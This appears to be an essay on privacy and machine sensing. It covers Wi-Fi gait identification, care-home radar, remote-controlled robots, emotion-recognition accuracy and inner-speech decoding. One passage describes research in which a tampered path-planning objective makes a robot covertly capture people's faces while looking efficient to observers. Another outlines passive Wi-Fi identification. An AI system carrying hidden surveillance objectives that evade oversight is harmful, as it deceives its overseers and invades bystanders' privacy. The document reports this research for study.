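Walls and people absorb and reflect Wi-Fi signals, so somebody who walks between a router and a laptop changes the signal that arrives. Wi-Fi devices already measure such changes to correct errors. The detailed measurement, called channel state information, is hard to extract from most devices because doing so requires special firmware that works with only a few network cards.

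Newer networks make a similar measurement much easier to get. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers have been able to aim their signals at a particular device, a technique called beamforming. To do this, the router regularly sends out a test signal, and each device replies with a compressed report on how the signal reached it. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password.

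In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested whether these reports could identify people. They recorded 197 people walking through a Wi-Fi network at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Each person walked there and back 20 times normally, then fewer times with a backpack, carrying a crate, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. Four sets of antennas recorded the walks from different positions, including one in the next room.

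Technical faults reduced the number of people with usable reports to 161. The researchers trained a neural network on four-fifths of the normal walks and tested it on the rest. It picked the right person 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the antennas in the next room. The same kind of network, trained on channel state information from 170 people, was right 82.4 per cent of the time.

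The network was probably recognising the people themselves, not differences between recording sessions such as a small change in the equipment. When the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room from between two participants' sessions, it matched them to the person before or after only about 2 per cent of the time.

The method works only if an attacker has earlier recordings of the person, labelled as belonging together. When the researchers trained the network on reports from one position and tested it on reports from another, accuracy usually fell below 5 per cent. The participants were young, averaging 23 years old, and the researchers had asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. Nobody took part for more than an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would recognise someone a month later in different shoes.

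An attacker can recognise a person without knowing their name, which Todt et al. compare to recognising somebody you see on the bus every morning. They imagine a government that records people through a café's Wi-Fi. When a woman walks past with her phone, the government can link her walk to the phone's signal. If she later goes to a protest without the phone, the recording of her walk still identifies her. KIT's press office (2025) reported the researchers' warning about authoritarian states and their request for privacy safeguards in 802.11bf, a standard for Wi-Fi sensing.

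*Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) suggests that beamforming feedback reports contain more than their compressed form implies. According to the paper, nearly all modern Wi-Fi devices support these reports. If the replying device has only one antenna, an attacker can use a formula to reconstruct the channel state information from its report. The paper is about fooling security systems that recognise users and devices by their effect on radio signals, but its result also means that anyone who records a single-antenna device's broadcast report can calculate a measurement that used to require special firmware.

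The Karlsruhe experiment is almost the opposite of the body scanner. Nobody saw the participants' bodies or entered a private room, but the recordings were clearly personal data. The researchers had told participants that they would collect biometric data, which European law gives special protection. The main loss is informational, because others can now recognise a person who thought she was anonymous.

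Todt and colleagues complain that many engineers who build such systems nevertheless describe them as protecting privacy. One explanation, from the legal scholar Julie Cohen's *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure* (2008), is that people who think about privacy in terms of seeing and being seen easily conclude that there is no privacy problem if nobody is seeing anything.

In Bentham's panopticon, prisoners behave as if they are being watched, whether or not anyone is watching. The Karlsruhe team calls the surveillance that Wi-Fi makes possible an "inverse panopticon" because people near a router behave as if they are unobserved even when someone is watching them.

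Wi-Fi also illustrates one of Stevens's objections in *Kyllo*. He thought it perverse to withdraw protection once a technology is in general public use, because the threat to privacy grows as the equipment spreads. Wi-Fi cards are far more common now than thermal imagers were in 1992. A court could reply that the cards are in general use but the software that recognises a person's walk is not, though software can spread quickly.

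### Depth, thermal and radar sensors

Suppose the care home decides that a camera in Mrs Pugh's bedroom is too intrusive and looks for something that records less. Schulz, Herstad and Holone (2018), in *Privacy at Home*, describe three possibilities, all of which they imagine fitting to a robot that helps an older person at home:

- A depth camera measures the distance to everything in front of it, so it produces the shapes in a room but not an ordinary photograph.
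- A thermal camera measures temperature, so a person appears as a warm figure.
- An ultra-wideband radio sensor, a kind of radar, detects movements as small as breathing or a heartbeat from several metres away, and it can do so through a wall.

Software can also reduce the pictures from the cameras to a skeleton of moving lines, much as the designers of the bathroom robot did.

These sensors reduce some losses. If a thermal recording of Mrs Pugh in the bath leaked, strangers would have trouble recognising her, and she would probably be less embarrassed than by a photograph. But a carer who looks at the live picture still watches her get into the bath naked, wash and get out. Mrs Pugh might reasonably say that the lack of colour makes little difference to her.

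Leaving out the face doesn't make the information anonymous. Hundreds of people walk through the same airport scanner, so a picture without a face could belong to any of them. But almost everything recorded from Mrs Pugh's bed is about her, and anyone with a list of residents can work out that the log entry "occupant of room 12, restless from two until four" refers to her.

Radar might show the staff nothing that looks like a body, but it can sense through walls, so Mrs Pugh can't get away from it by closing the bathroom door. It may also pick up the breathing of the man asleep in the next room, who never agreed to be monitored.

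Sensors that run all the time also build up a history. Schulz and his co-authors borrow the idea of a "temporal boundary" from Leysia Palen and Paul Dourish, who argue that privacy depends partly on how long information lasts. Knowing that you made one phone call is different from having a list of all your calls, with dates, times and durations. Similarly, a recording of one night of Mrs Pugh's breathing reveals little, but a year of recordings might show that her heart is failing before she has told anyone that she is short of breath.

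Schulz and colleagues treat turning sensors on and off as one of their dilemmas. If Mrs Pugh switches the sensor off whenever she has a bath, she gets her privacy back, but nobody will get an alert if she slips.

In a study summarised by Schulz and his co-authors, Syrdal and colleagues interviewed people about having a robot at home and asked what it should record. None of them was completely comfortable with the robot recording information, but they tolerated it if the purpose was obvious. Tolerance is weaker than approval, and the questions were about a robot, not a sensor on a wall. By this standard, a fall alarm would do fairly well. A radar that measures heartbeats all night would need more explaining, because its purpose might not be obvious to an 84-year-old.

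### Robots that somebody else can steer

Some robots let a remote user see through their cameras and drive them around. The simplest are video calls on wheels, which doctors, for example, can use to visit patients from a distance. Rueben and Smart (2016), in *Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that these robots let the remote user decide where the camera points, a choice the person at home makes in an ordinary video call. The remote user can look around a room or drive into another one against the residents' wishes.

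If an operator drives a robot uninvited into Mrs Pugh's bedroom while she is changing, he invades her physical privacy both by seeing her undressed and by putting a machine he controls in her room. The robot's presence would invade her physical privacy even if its camera were broken. If he also reads the letters on her table, she loses informational privacy too.

Engineers can blur the image a robot sends its operator, so that the operator can find the laundry basket without seeing the photographs on the wall. Schulz et al. mention several experiments with such filters, including one on how they affect the operator's work. Filters limit what the operator sees, but they would not stop a robot from coming in without knocking.

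The effect on privacy is less clear when nobody is operating the robot. A robot vacuum cleaner that enters the bathroom might reduce privacy no more than a cat would, but Rueben and Smart point out that some robots, unlike cats, can record and transmit what they sense in a form that people can use. They think robots can also violate personal space and solitude, but only if people treat them as somewhat human. On this view, whether the robot in the bathroom reduces Mrs Pugh's physical privacy depends partly on how she reacts to it.

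A robot's movements matter as well as its cameras. A robot usually plans a path by comparing possible routes and taking the shortest. In *Robots as AI Double Agents*, Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) changed how the robot measured routes, so that any stretch that brought somebody's head into the camera's view counted as shorter than it was, and every other stretch counted as longer.

Suppose a robot has to take a cup to the kitchen. One route is 4 metres long and never brings Mrs Pugh's face into view. The other is 5 metres long and keeps her face in view the whole way. An ordinary planner takes the shorter route. With a weight of 2, the altered planner doubles the first length to 8 and halves the second to 2.5, so the robot takes the second route. It still clears away the cup, but somebody also gets several seconds of video of her face.

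Reversing the weights makes the robot avoid looking at people, so the same method can protect them. The first route then has a penalty of 2 and the second has a penalty of 10.

Shome and his co-authors tried this in simulations of a robot arm working opposite one or three people, and of a mobile robot moving among people. Small changes to the planner's objective function could make a robot's camera capture much more of the people nearby, sometimes with little increase in path length. An observer who only checked whether the robot worked efficiently might therefore notice nothing wrong. The simulated people stood still, and the planner already had the positions of their heads, so this would be harder with a real robot.

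A robot's movements can also reveal information about a person without a camera. Shome and colleagues remark that a robot that avoids you "is also tracking you". If Mrs Pugh's vacuum cleaner goes round an obstacle beside her bed every morning until eleven, somebody with the route map might conclude that she is sitting there. The simulations didn't cover this kind of leak, but it is possible because a robot has to detect that something is there to steer round a person.

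### Watching through a wall, or finding out later

Kyllo's imager, the Karlsruhe antennas and the radar all reveal something about what is happening on the other side of a wall. It isn't obvious whether this is a loss of physical or informational privacy. Cohen observes that American constitutional law is stricter about tools that let police "see" activities in the home as they happen than about tools for discovering them afterwards. Police may go through rubbish left out for collection, for example, but may not listen through the wall. She suggests that *Kyllo* seemed hard because it fell on the boundary.

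Koops and colleagues use her contrast to separate physical privacy, in a broad sense, from informational privacy. On their reading, observing an activity directly reduces physical privacy, and discovering it indirectly reduces informational privacy.

Timing alone can't separate the two. If a carer records Mrs Pugh undressing and watches the video the next day, she would say that he had watched her undress, even though he found out afterwards. Someone who reads her electricity meter live learns that she has just put the kettle on, but has hardly watched her make tea. Directness separates the two better, though Scalia's point about inference means that directness is a matter of degree.

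Stevens was in dissent, but his test helps to distinguish degrees of intrusion. The test is whether the device gives its user roughly what a person in the room would see, hear or feel. Someone who follows Mrs Pugh's breathing by radar gets something like what he would get by sitting beside her bed in the dark, so she loses physical privacy. The agents outside Kyllo's house learned much less than they would have by standing in his garage, so the privacy he lost was mostly informational. Identifying someone from Wi-Fi reports is more like recognising her footsteps in a corridor, which reveals who is there and very little else.

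Cohen would go further, because she thinks surveillance can alter a place whether or not anyone is watching or keeping records. Her example is a woman reading a newspaper at a café in a plaza where the owner of an office building has installed old-fashioned cameras. The tapes are probably reused after a few days and never linked to anything else. Many privacy theorists would say the woman has nothing to complain about, but Cohen argues that the cameras have made the plaza a different sort of place, because the woman can avoid them only by staying away and can't tell who is behind them.

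This describes the bedroom with a radar on the wall very well, but it fits secret Wi-Fi sensing only in part. People who walk past the Karlsruhe team's imaginary café can't avoid its signals or find out who is recording them, but they don't know this, so the street feels the same as before. It might feel different if they learned what the router could do.

The table of cases leaves out psychological privacy because nobody in these examples used the sensors to work out what people were thinking or feeling.

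| System | What it captured | What was stored | Who could see it | Privacy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body scanner with a remote officer | A blurred picture of the body under the clothes | Nothing after the officer cleared the passenger | An officer who never saw the passenger | Physical |
| Body scanner with a standard drawing | A scan of the same body | No image in airports | Staff at the machine, who saw only the drawing and any marks on it | Little, unless a mark led to questions or a pat-down |
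| Thermal imager outside Kyllo's house | Heat from the roof and walls | A videotape | Federal agents | Informational; the justices disagreed about whether it was also a search of the home |
| Wi-Fi reports in the Karlsruhe study | Changes in radio signals as people walked past | Recordings of each walk | The researchers; in a real attack, anyone in range | Informational, through loss of anonymity |
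| Depth or thermal camera in a bedroom | The shape or warmth of a body | Depends on the care home | Staff who open the picture | Physical and informational |
| Radar in a bedroom | Movement, breathing and heartbeat, even through walls | Depends on the care home | Staff who read the signal or the log | Physical and informational, possibly for the neighbour too |
| Robot with a remote operator | Video from wherever the operator drives it | Depends on the company | The operator | Physical, by sight and by entry; often informational |

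## Does a machine that infers feelings or thoughts invade privacy, even when it is wrong?

The agents outside Kyllo's house measured heat and inferred that there were lamps inside. Software that estimates a mood relies on inference even more, because no sensor detects sadness. A camera detects light from a face, and the software estimates the mood from that. Suppose the unit on Mrs Pugh's wall scores her as miserable because she is squinting into the sun. The staff would then believe something false about her feelings, and it isn't obvious whether she would have lost any privacy.

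### From a face to a label

Emotion recognition starts with a signal, such as video, a voice recording or the electrical conductance of the skin. Software turns the signal into features, which are measurements that might relate to emotion. For faces, many systems have used the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It numbers each visible muscle movement, so 4 is a lowered brow, 6 is raised cheeks and 12 is lip corners pulled up. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, then turns the features into a label. A lowered brow and tight lips might produce "anger, 0.7".

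In many newer systems, a neural network learns which features to use from thousands of labelled examples. General AI models that accept pictures can also judge emotion without special training if someone gives them a photograph or frames from a video and asks what emotion the person shows. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) tested two such models on up to sixteen frames from each video, without sound.

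Whatever the method, somebody has to decide what the right label is. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) separates the emotion a person has, the emotion she expresses and the emotion other people perceive. The paper is about social media posts, where researchers can ask the person who wrote a post which emotion she meant to express. Asking gives better labels but takes more time and money. Nobody can ask the people in photographs collected from the web, so strangers label the pictures by looking at them.

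The strangers who label the faces often disagree, and researchers usually keep the majority's choice. A model can therefore be marked wrong for an answer that some of the strangers also gave. Many tests also reuse the same collections of faces. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists three face tests from 2025 that draw on a single collection, RAF-DB. If the people who labelled it tended to mistake tiredness for sadness, all three tests would reward models for doing the same.

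So a high accuracy score may mean only that the software's output matches strangers' judgments. Such software could predict very well what a visitor would think of Mrs Pugh's expression, but that is less useful to the staff than knowing how she feels.

### How much a face reveals

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that faces show feelings. For six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, it examined whether people who have the emotion usually make the expected face, and whether people who make that face usually have the emotion.

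A statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that the expected face appeared during an emotional episode 22 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. This is better than chance, but a camera that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most angry people.

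There was less evidence on the second question, because most studies hadn't reported how often the face appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues point out that people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. People can also deliberately produce the smile with wrinkles around the eyes that many psychologists thought only real happiness could cause. Signals from the body were no more reliable. In anger, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same.

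Some psychologists think each emotion has a core expression, and that people depart from it because they hide their feelings or follow local customs. If so, the low figures don't disprove the theory, but a camera in an office still can't reliably infer the feelings of people who hide them.

There is no objective measure of emotion either. Researchers compare a participant's face with what the participant reports feeling, what observers think the participant feels, or the emotion the researchers expect a snake or an electric shock to cause. All three depend on somebody's judgment, so it is hard to prove a detector right and nearly as hard to prove it wrong.

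The best evidence on the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later and much larger study in which people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos. The average facial reaction to a video predicted the average feeling about it very well, but individuals varied a great deal. A cinema might therefore learn from 500 faces that a film is sad and still be unable to tell whether a particular viewer is sad.

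### What current models can do

Software of the late 2010s struggled even to detect facial muscle movements, a step that comes before identifying an emotion. Barrett and colleagues report that 38 programs entered a 2017 contest to detect these movements in everyday photographs, and their accuracy was below 83 per cent.

Models have become much better at matching human observers. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, re-ran a test in which four psychology experts rated 2,500 portraits for 40 emotions. The test's designers had concluded that general models did no better, on average, than random guessing. One reason for the poor result was that the designers had told the models to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that found three had to make up 22.

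Hallmen and colleagues instead asked eleven fairly small models one yes-or-no question per emotion, and used the probability each model gave to "yes". They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, the models' average agreement with an expert was 0.55, compared with 0.47 between two experts. All eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did.

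This is a real achievement, but the portraits were computer-generated, so there were no feelings to detect. The experts hardly agreed on most of the 40 emotions, and their agreement averaged 0.20 across the whole list. When Hallmen and colleagues tried real photographs of people posing, the new way of asking helped only a little, and not with every model.

Emotions are harder to infer in poor conditions. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven general models on clips in which the face or the sound was degraded or missing. All of them scored below 50 on a 100-point measure that counts both missed emotions and false alarms. With the face degraded, removing the sound lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash's score from about 50 to 37. Several of the seven were small, cheap versions, and stronger models were available by then, so the scores may understate what the best models could do. Still, footage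 of someone in bed at three in the morning, with half their face in the pillow, is closer to these clips than to a portrait.

There is less evidence on how well machines infer the emotions people report having. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared the emotions people named with those that language models inferred from their written accounts of their experiences. Without worked examples, no model got more than 40 per cent right. These were older models working from text, so the result doesn't show how well a 2026 model infers emotions from a face.

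The models' stated confidence can also mislead. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on 535 recordings of emotional German speech and let it choose its own words. Its average confidence was 0.82, but its words matched the official labels only 30 per cent of the time. Part of the gap comes from vocabulary, since Gemini described disgusted voices as annoyed, contemptuous or resigned. But a manager who sees "82 per cent confident" will probably think the label is right four times out of five.

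### A thousand workers

Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes when the emotion it looks for is rare. Take a company with 1,000 workers, 50 of whom are angry. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the angry workers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
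| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 people, of whom 40, about 30 per cent, are angry. The other 95 are calm workers flagged by mistake. The detector flags 80 per cent of angry workers and only 10 per cent of calm ones, but the company has nineteen calm workers for every angry one.

The company could still advertise the detector as about 90 per cent accurate, because it gives the right answer for 895 people, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 95 per cent accurate. If the engineers cut the rate of wrong flags from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the detector would flag 59 people, of whom about 68 per cent would be angry. On a day with only 10 angry workers, the original detector would flag 107 people, of whom 8 would be angry.

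In tests for *EmoS* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 correctly identified 77 per cent of the angry samples, and 67 per cent of the samples it labelled angry were angry. That 67 per cent would be lower in any office where anger is rarer than it was in the test.

### Do the 95 lose any privacy?

Parent thought that only knowledge reduces privacy, so he would say that the 95 calm workers have lost none. Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, treats informational privacy as a relation between a person, some true statements about her, and an audience. She has privacy if the audience neither knows these statements nor has good grounds for believing them. The audience matters because a man may want to hide a prison sentence from his new friends but not from everybody.

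Like Parent, Blaauw thinks people can have informational privacy only about what is true. He imagines a man called John, who believes that his father is a convicted murderer and tells nobody. John's mother made the story up. Blaauw says John only thought he had privacy about this, because there was nothing to be private about. By the same reasoning, the 95 have no anger for anyone to discover. But Blaauw's account covers only informational privacy, so he could still agree that they lose some other kind of privacy when a camera is pointed at them all day.

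The philosopher David Matheson thinks that only knowledge reduces privacy. A manager who understands the detector can't know that a flagged worker is angry, because most flagged workers aren't. So on Matheson's view, even the 40 flagged workers who really are angry keep their privacy.

Blaauw thinks privacy comes in degrees, and that a true belief can reduce it without amounting to knowledge, as long as there is some good reason for the belief. On his view, if you merely guess correctly that he killed his cat, he loses no privacy. *The Epistemology of Privacy* (2025), a thesis from Amsterdam, defends similar conditions. The information must be true, somebody must believe it, and the belief must have some merit as a belief. On either view, the 40 lose a little privacy if the manager has good enough reason to believe the flags, which is doubtful at 30 per cent.

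The strangest result is that if the manager now knows anyone's feelings, they are those of the calm workers whom the detector did not flag. Of the 865 people without a flag, 855 are calm, or nearly 99 per cent.

Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, offers a way to explain why this sounds wrong. By convention, we assume that our colleagues aren't depressed or seriously ill, and that their fathers aren't murderers. Confirming one of these polite assumptions hardly reduces a person's privacy. A manager who learns that Dave from accounts is calm learns only what he would have assumed anyway.

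The knowledge account has the advantage of keeping privacy distinct from accuracy. A worker's complaint that the company wrongly flagged her as angry is different from a complaint that it found out she was angry. But the account also implies that a company protects its workers' privacy by buying an inaccurate detector, which few workers would welcome.

Schneider tests this sort of view with a case in which an employer opens a worker's letter and reads that she has Covid, but the result was a false positive. If only true information can violate privacy, the employer hasn't invaded her privacy about her illness, and someone who hacks a hospital's database violates the privacy of only those patients whose diagnoses were correct.

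A defender can reply that the employer learned some truths, such as that she took a test and that the letter reported it as positive, just as the manager learns that the software labelled a worker angry and perhaps that she frowned at 10.15. Schneider thinks these facts are not what bothers the person.

False beliefs about people can also lead them to reveal true things about themselves. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose work Schneider discusses, describes a woman who answers rumours about her sex life by revealing that she is single and celibate. Similarly, a worker asked to explain why a system flagged her might have to tell her manager that she has a migraine, or that her marriage is breaking up. But this argument applies only when people explain themselves, so it doesn't cover a worker who never learns that she was flagged.

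### The attempt, the treatment and the performance

Another possibility is that the company wrongs the 95 by trying. Schneider considers a case from the philosopher Klemens Kappel, in which a burglar with poor German reads a letter to his neighbour Adam and wrongly concludes that Adam belongs to a neo-Nazi party. The burglar did everything he could to find out the facts and failed only through bad luck. Schneider suggests that one could call this an attempted violation of privacy, just as the law punishes a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket.

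This suits the detector well, and it also applies to the workers without flags, since the company was trying to read them too.

A manager who consults horoscopes to find out who is angry is also trying to infer feelings, but the attempt is hopeless, and his staff would probably not take it seriously. The detector may be different because it has some chance of success. A worker it flags is about six times as likely to be angry as the average worker. Unlike an astrologer, who needs only people's birthdays, it also has to watch their faces all day.

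Schneider prefers to drop the requirement of truth. She proposes that a false belief can reduce someone's privacy if the person who holds it has good grounds for it. This excludes made-up rumours, which are closer to defamation. She compares this to discrimination, where an employer who treats a man badly because he wrongly thinks the man belongs to a religious minority has discriminated against him, not merely tried to.

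Her proposal fits the Covid letter better than it fits the detector. A manager who knows that 70 per cent of flags are wrong has no good grounds for believing one, so the 95 would still lose no privacy. If a salesman had convinced him that the detector was nearly always right, he might have good grounds, and then the 95 would lose privacy. The loss would depend partly on what the salesman had told him.

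The comparison with discrimination also suggests that the wrong lies in how the manager uses the inference. If he takes a flagged worker off the good shifts, he harms her whether or not she is angry. This is a strong complaint, but it seems to be about fairness rather than privacy, because he could do the same to someone who had told him openly that she was furious. It also doesn't apply if the manager looks at the flag and does nothing.

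The last possibility is that people have to manage their faces, as Mrs Pugh did. This affects only people who know or suspect that the software is there, but once the workers know, it affects all 1,000 of them, including the 855 whom the detector correctly passes over. It is a mental intrusion even when the detector is wrong. Mistakes may make it worse, since workers can't rely on being calm to avoid being flagged.

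In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch argues that the American agency's bulk collection might have violated people's right to privacy without reducing their privacy. Schneider rejects this possibility, because she thinks a right to privacy can only protect privacy. Someone who accepts Munch's view can say that the company violated the 95 people's right to privacy even though their feelings stayed private.

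The best account of a secret detector seems to be that the company wronged the 95 workers by trying to find out what they felt, even though it failed. If the workers know about the detector, they can also complain that they must keep up an expression for it, and that complaint doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge.

### People read each other's faces all day

A company could answer that it only looked at what was already visible. Thomson would agree that the workers had waived the right not to be looked at. If the company is allowed to look at their faces, it may also be allowed to draw conclusions from them.

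Several writers reject that last step. The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argued in 2019 that a person who lets some facts become public doesn't give up her right over the private facts that others can infer from them. On their view, a woman who buys vitamins and unscented soap in front of a shop assistant still has a right to privacy about a pregnancy inferred from those purchases.

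In an earlier paper, Munch used Thomson's example of a safe to argue that there need be no moral difference between looking inside it with an X-ray machine and using software to predict its contents, if the two methods give roughly equally strong evidence. An emotion-recognition flag that is right 30 per cent of the time is much weaker evidence than an X-ray picture, so his argument is a clearer objection to accurate detectors than to inaccurate ones.

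The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt take almost the opposite approach. In 2019 they proposed a right to "reasonable inferences". An organisation that wanted to draw a risky conclusion about someone would have to show that its data were relevant and its method reliable, and that person could challenge the result. This would help the 95 a lot but the 40 less, because a company with an excellent detector could pass the reliability test.

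One objection to calling such inferences an invasion of privacy is that people infer one another's feelings from their faces all day. A neighbour who notices that you have been crying hasn't violated your rights. Schneider gives the example of someone who sees an acquaintance having treatment on a cancer ward and correctly concludes that she has cancer. If inference from visible evidence were a violation, ordinary kindness would often involve one, because it depends on noticing how other people feel.

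The objection is right about inference, but the neighbour and the company differ in other ways. Kappel thinks the wrong in a privacy violation depends on how someone got the information. The neighbour saw your face because you were talking to him, while the company installed equipment to look. You can also see the neighbour looking and turn away, and he can tactfully pretend he hasn't noticed, which is what Westin meant by reserve. The neighbour will probably have forgotten by next week, and he doesn't decide whether you keep your job.

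None of these differences depends on a computer. A supervisor who walked round the office every ten minutes, writing down who looked cross, would be doing what the detector does, and the workers would object to him too. So the company can't defend the detector by pointing out that people read faces, because a person who read faces this way would also be invading privacy.

### Emotional privacy at work

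Interviews suggest that workers draw a similar line. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each in 2021. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their feelings or other inner states, and most of these six dealt with the public. The other nine imagined such software being added to the monitoring they already had. Roemmich and colleagues introduced the term "emotional privacy" for privacy over one's emotions.

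The workers accepted that an employer might care how they behaved, but several thought their feelings were none of its business. A social worker didn't mind staff surveys that asked how she felt, because she could choose what to answer, but she did mind software that inferred her feelings from her writing or her body. A schoolteacher objected even to an employer learning that she was happy in her job. Her objection counts against Schneider's idea that confirming a harmless assumption takes almost nothing away.

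Some monitored workers had changed their facial expressions and voices. A customer service worker described software that prompted her with "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" A teacher whose employer analysed her voice and expressions during remote lessons controlled both to hide her dislike of an automated lesson plan. Her employer used the results to coach teachers in how they should feel about the lessons, and warned them that they might not be rehired.

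Sociologists use the term emotional labour for producing or hiding feelings because a job requires it. Roemmich and colleagues noticed that it can also protect privacy, since a false smile conceals what the worker feels. Employers use the software both to enforce the smile and to infer the feeling it hides.

In one story, as in Véliz's example, a false or incomplete reading pressured someone into revealing the truth. A healthcare aide told the researchers about a colleague who hadn't yet told their employer she was pregnant. After the software recorded negative emotions, the colleague felt she had to reveal the pregnancy to explain them. The employer told her to improve or leave, and she eventually left. The software may have been right that she was unhappy, but it couldn't identify the reason. The story is second-hand and doesn't include the employer's side.

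The workers also feared mistakes. A factory team leader said that people often thought she was upset when she was happy, and that software would probably do the same. She is Black, and Roemmich and colleagues cite research that found racial bias in anger-detection software. So the 95 people in the invented company might not be a random selection, and some workers might be wrongly flagged again and again.

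Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and nine of the workers were describing something they had only imagined. Later work points the same way but has similar limits. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues found that workers expected to either conform, for example by performing emotions, or refuse, for example by quitting. They argue that some harms would remain even if developers fixed the software's errors and bias.

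In a survey summarised by the University of Michigan School of Information, one-third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves in hypothetical uses of emotion recognition at work. Some expected that trying to get a good reading would make them anxious and distracted. In another article from the school, a worker with several health conditions said that knowing she was being analysed would itself harm her mental health.

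Consent gives little protection in these cases. One call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that his employer had asked staff to sign a form allowing the cameras to track their emotions. He said they signed to keep their jobs, and a colleague who refused had to leave. The European Union now bans most emotion recognition at work.

### Words from the brain

Neural decoding software turns recordings of brain activity into words, pictures or intentions. Unlike a camera, it doesn't depend on anything a person shows. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) decoded words that people said only in their heads.

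The four participants had lost most or all of their speech, three from the disease ALS and one from a stroke. Surgeons had placed tiny arrays of electrodes in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Such implants can already turn attempts to speak into text, but trying to speak tires people who are paralysed. The researchers wanted to know whether imagining the words would be enough.

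Three participants silently said sentences that appeared on a screen, while a computer decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the computer got 14, 24 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rates were between 26 and 54 per cent. A reader could often follow a sentence at the lower error rates, but about half the words would be wrong at the highest.

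These figures are more reliable than the ones for emotion recognition because the researchers knew which sentence they had shown, such as "I want some water", and could compare it with the computer's output. There is no equivalent way to check whether a worker is angry when a system labels her so.

The researchers also looked for words they hadn't asked for. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick to match. The recordings contained information about the arrows, apparently because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. When she had to remember only one arrow, or a line drawing, the software did no better than chance. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

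Free thought was much harder to decode. When people were asked to think about a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they were asked to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the sentences because, like the emotion researchers, they had no correct answer to compare them with, so they couldn't tell whether the sentences represented what the participants had been thinking.

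On Blaauw's account, nobody loses privacy when a decoder produces gibberish. The participants had also agreed to the experiment, so the attempt didn't wrong them. But if an insurer bought such a decoder and treated its output as a customer's real thoughts, the customer would be in the same position as the 95. The insurer could not easily excuse itself by saying the output was gibberish.

A more immediate risk is that a device meant to speak for its user will pick up and say aloud things she wants to keep to herself, such as her opinion of a visitor. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance.

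The researchers tested two safeguards. In one, they trained the decoder on both attempted and inner speech, with all the inner speech labelled as silence. This is possible partly because trying to speak produces a signal in the brain that imagining speech doesn't. The retrained decoder ignored inner speech and still handled attempted speech well, but the researchers tested it only on recordings, not in live use.

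The other safeguard was for people who want to communicate through inner speech. The device stays locked until the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one participant, it correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75 per cent of the time. That is a good result, but the lock would have many chances to fail with a user who thinks in words all day.

The lock controls the device's output. To detect the keyword, the device still has to process the brain activity before it, so somebody could in principle keep recordings of that activity. On the access account of privacy, the user loses no privacy as long as nobody decodes them. On the control account, it matters who can change the settings, as it did with the airport scanners.

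Kunz and colleagues say that decoding complete, intelligible sentences from free thought has not yet been possible, and that better recording technology might change this. They also think such decoding may remain limited in scope, because people differ in how much they think in words.

Mrs Pugh can smile at a camera when she wants to cry. Hiding what you think from electrodes is harder, but the participant with the arrows found that she could remember them as a picture instead of in words, and the recordings then contained less information about them. That works for three arrows, but it would be difficult to do with a more complex thought, such as whether to leave your husband.

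## How does being sensed by a machine affect people?

The fictional Mrs Pugh smiles at the unit on her wall because she expects it to react to her face. Evidence about real people comes from studies that filmed them at home, watched them on CCTV or asked them about robots. If people change what they do because of a camera, that is evidence of mental intrusion, even if nobody looks at the footage. Most of the surveys instead measure how much people worry about their data.

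### Ten homes in Finland

For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues put video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households. They also logged the use of computers, smartphones, wireless networks, televisions, DVD players and customer cards. The twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

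According to a university press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), computerized surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one of the study's participants. On a standard scale, it didn't cause anything as severe as depression or alcoholism. One household left the study after six months because the loss of privacy and anonymity had become unbearable.

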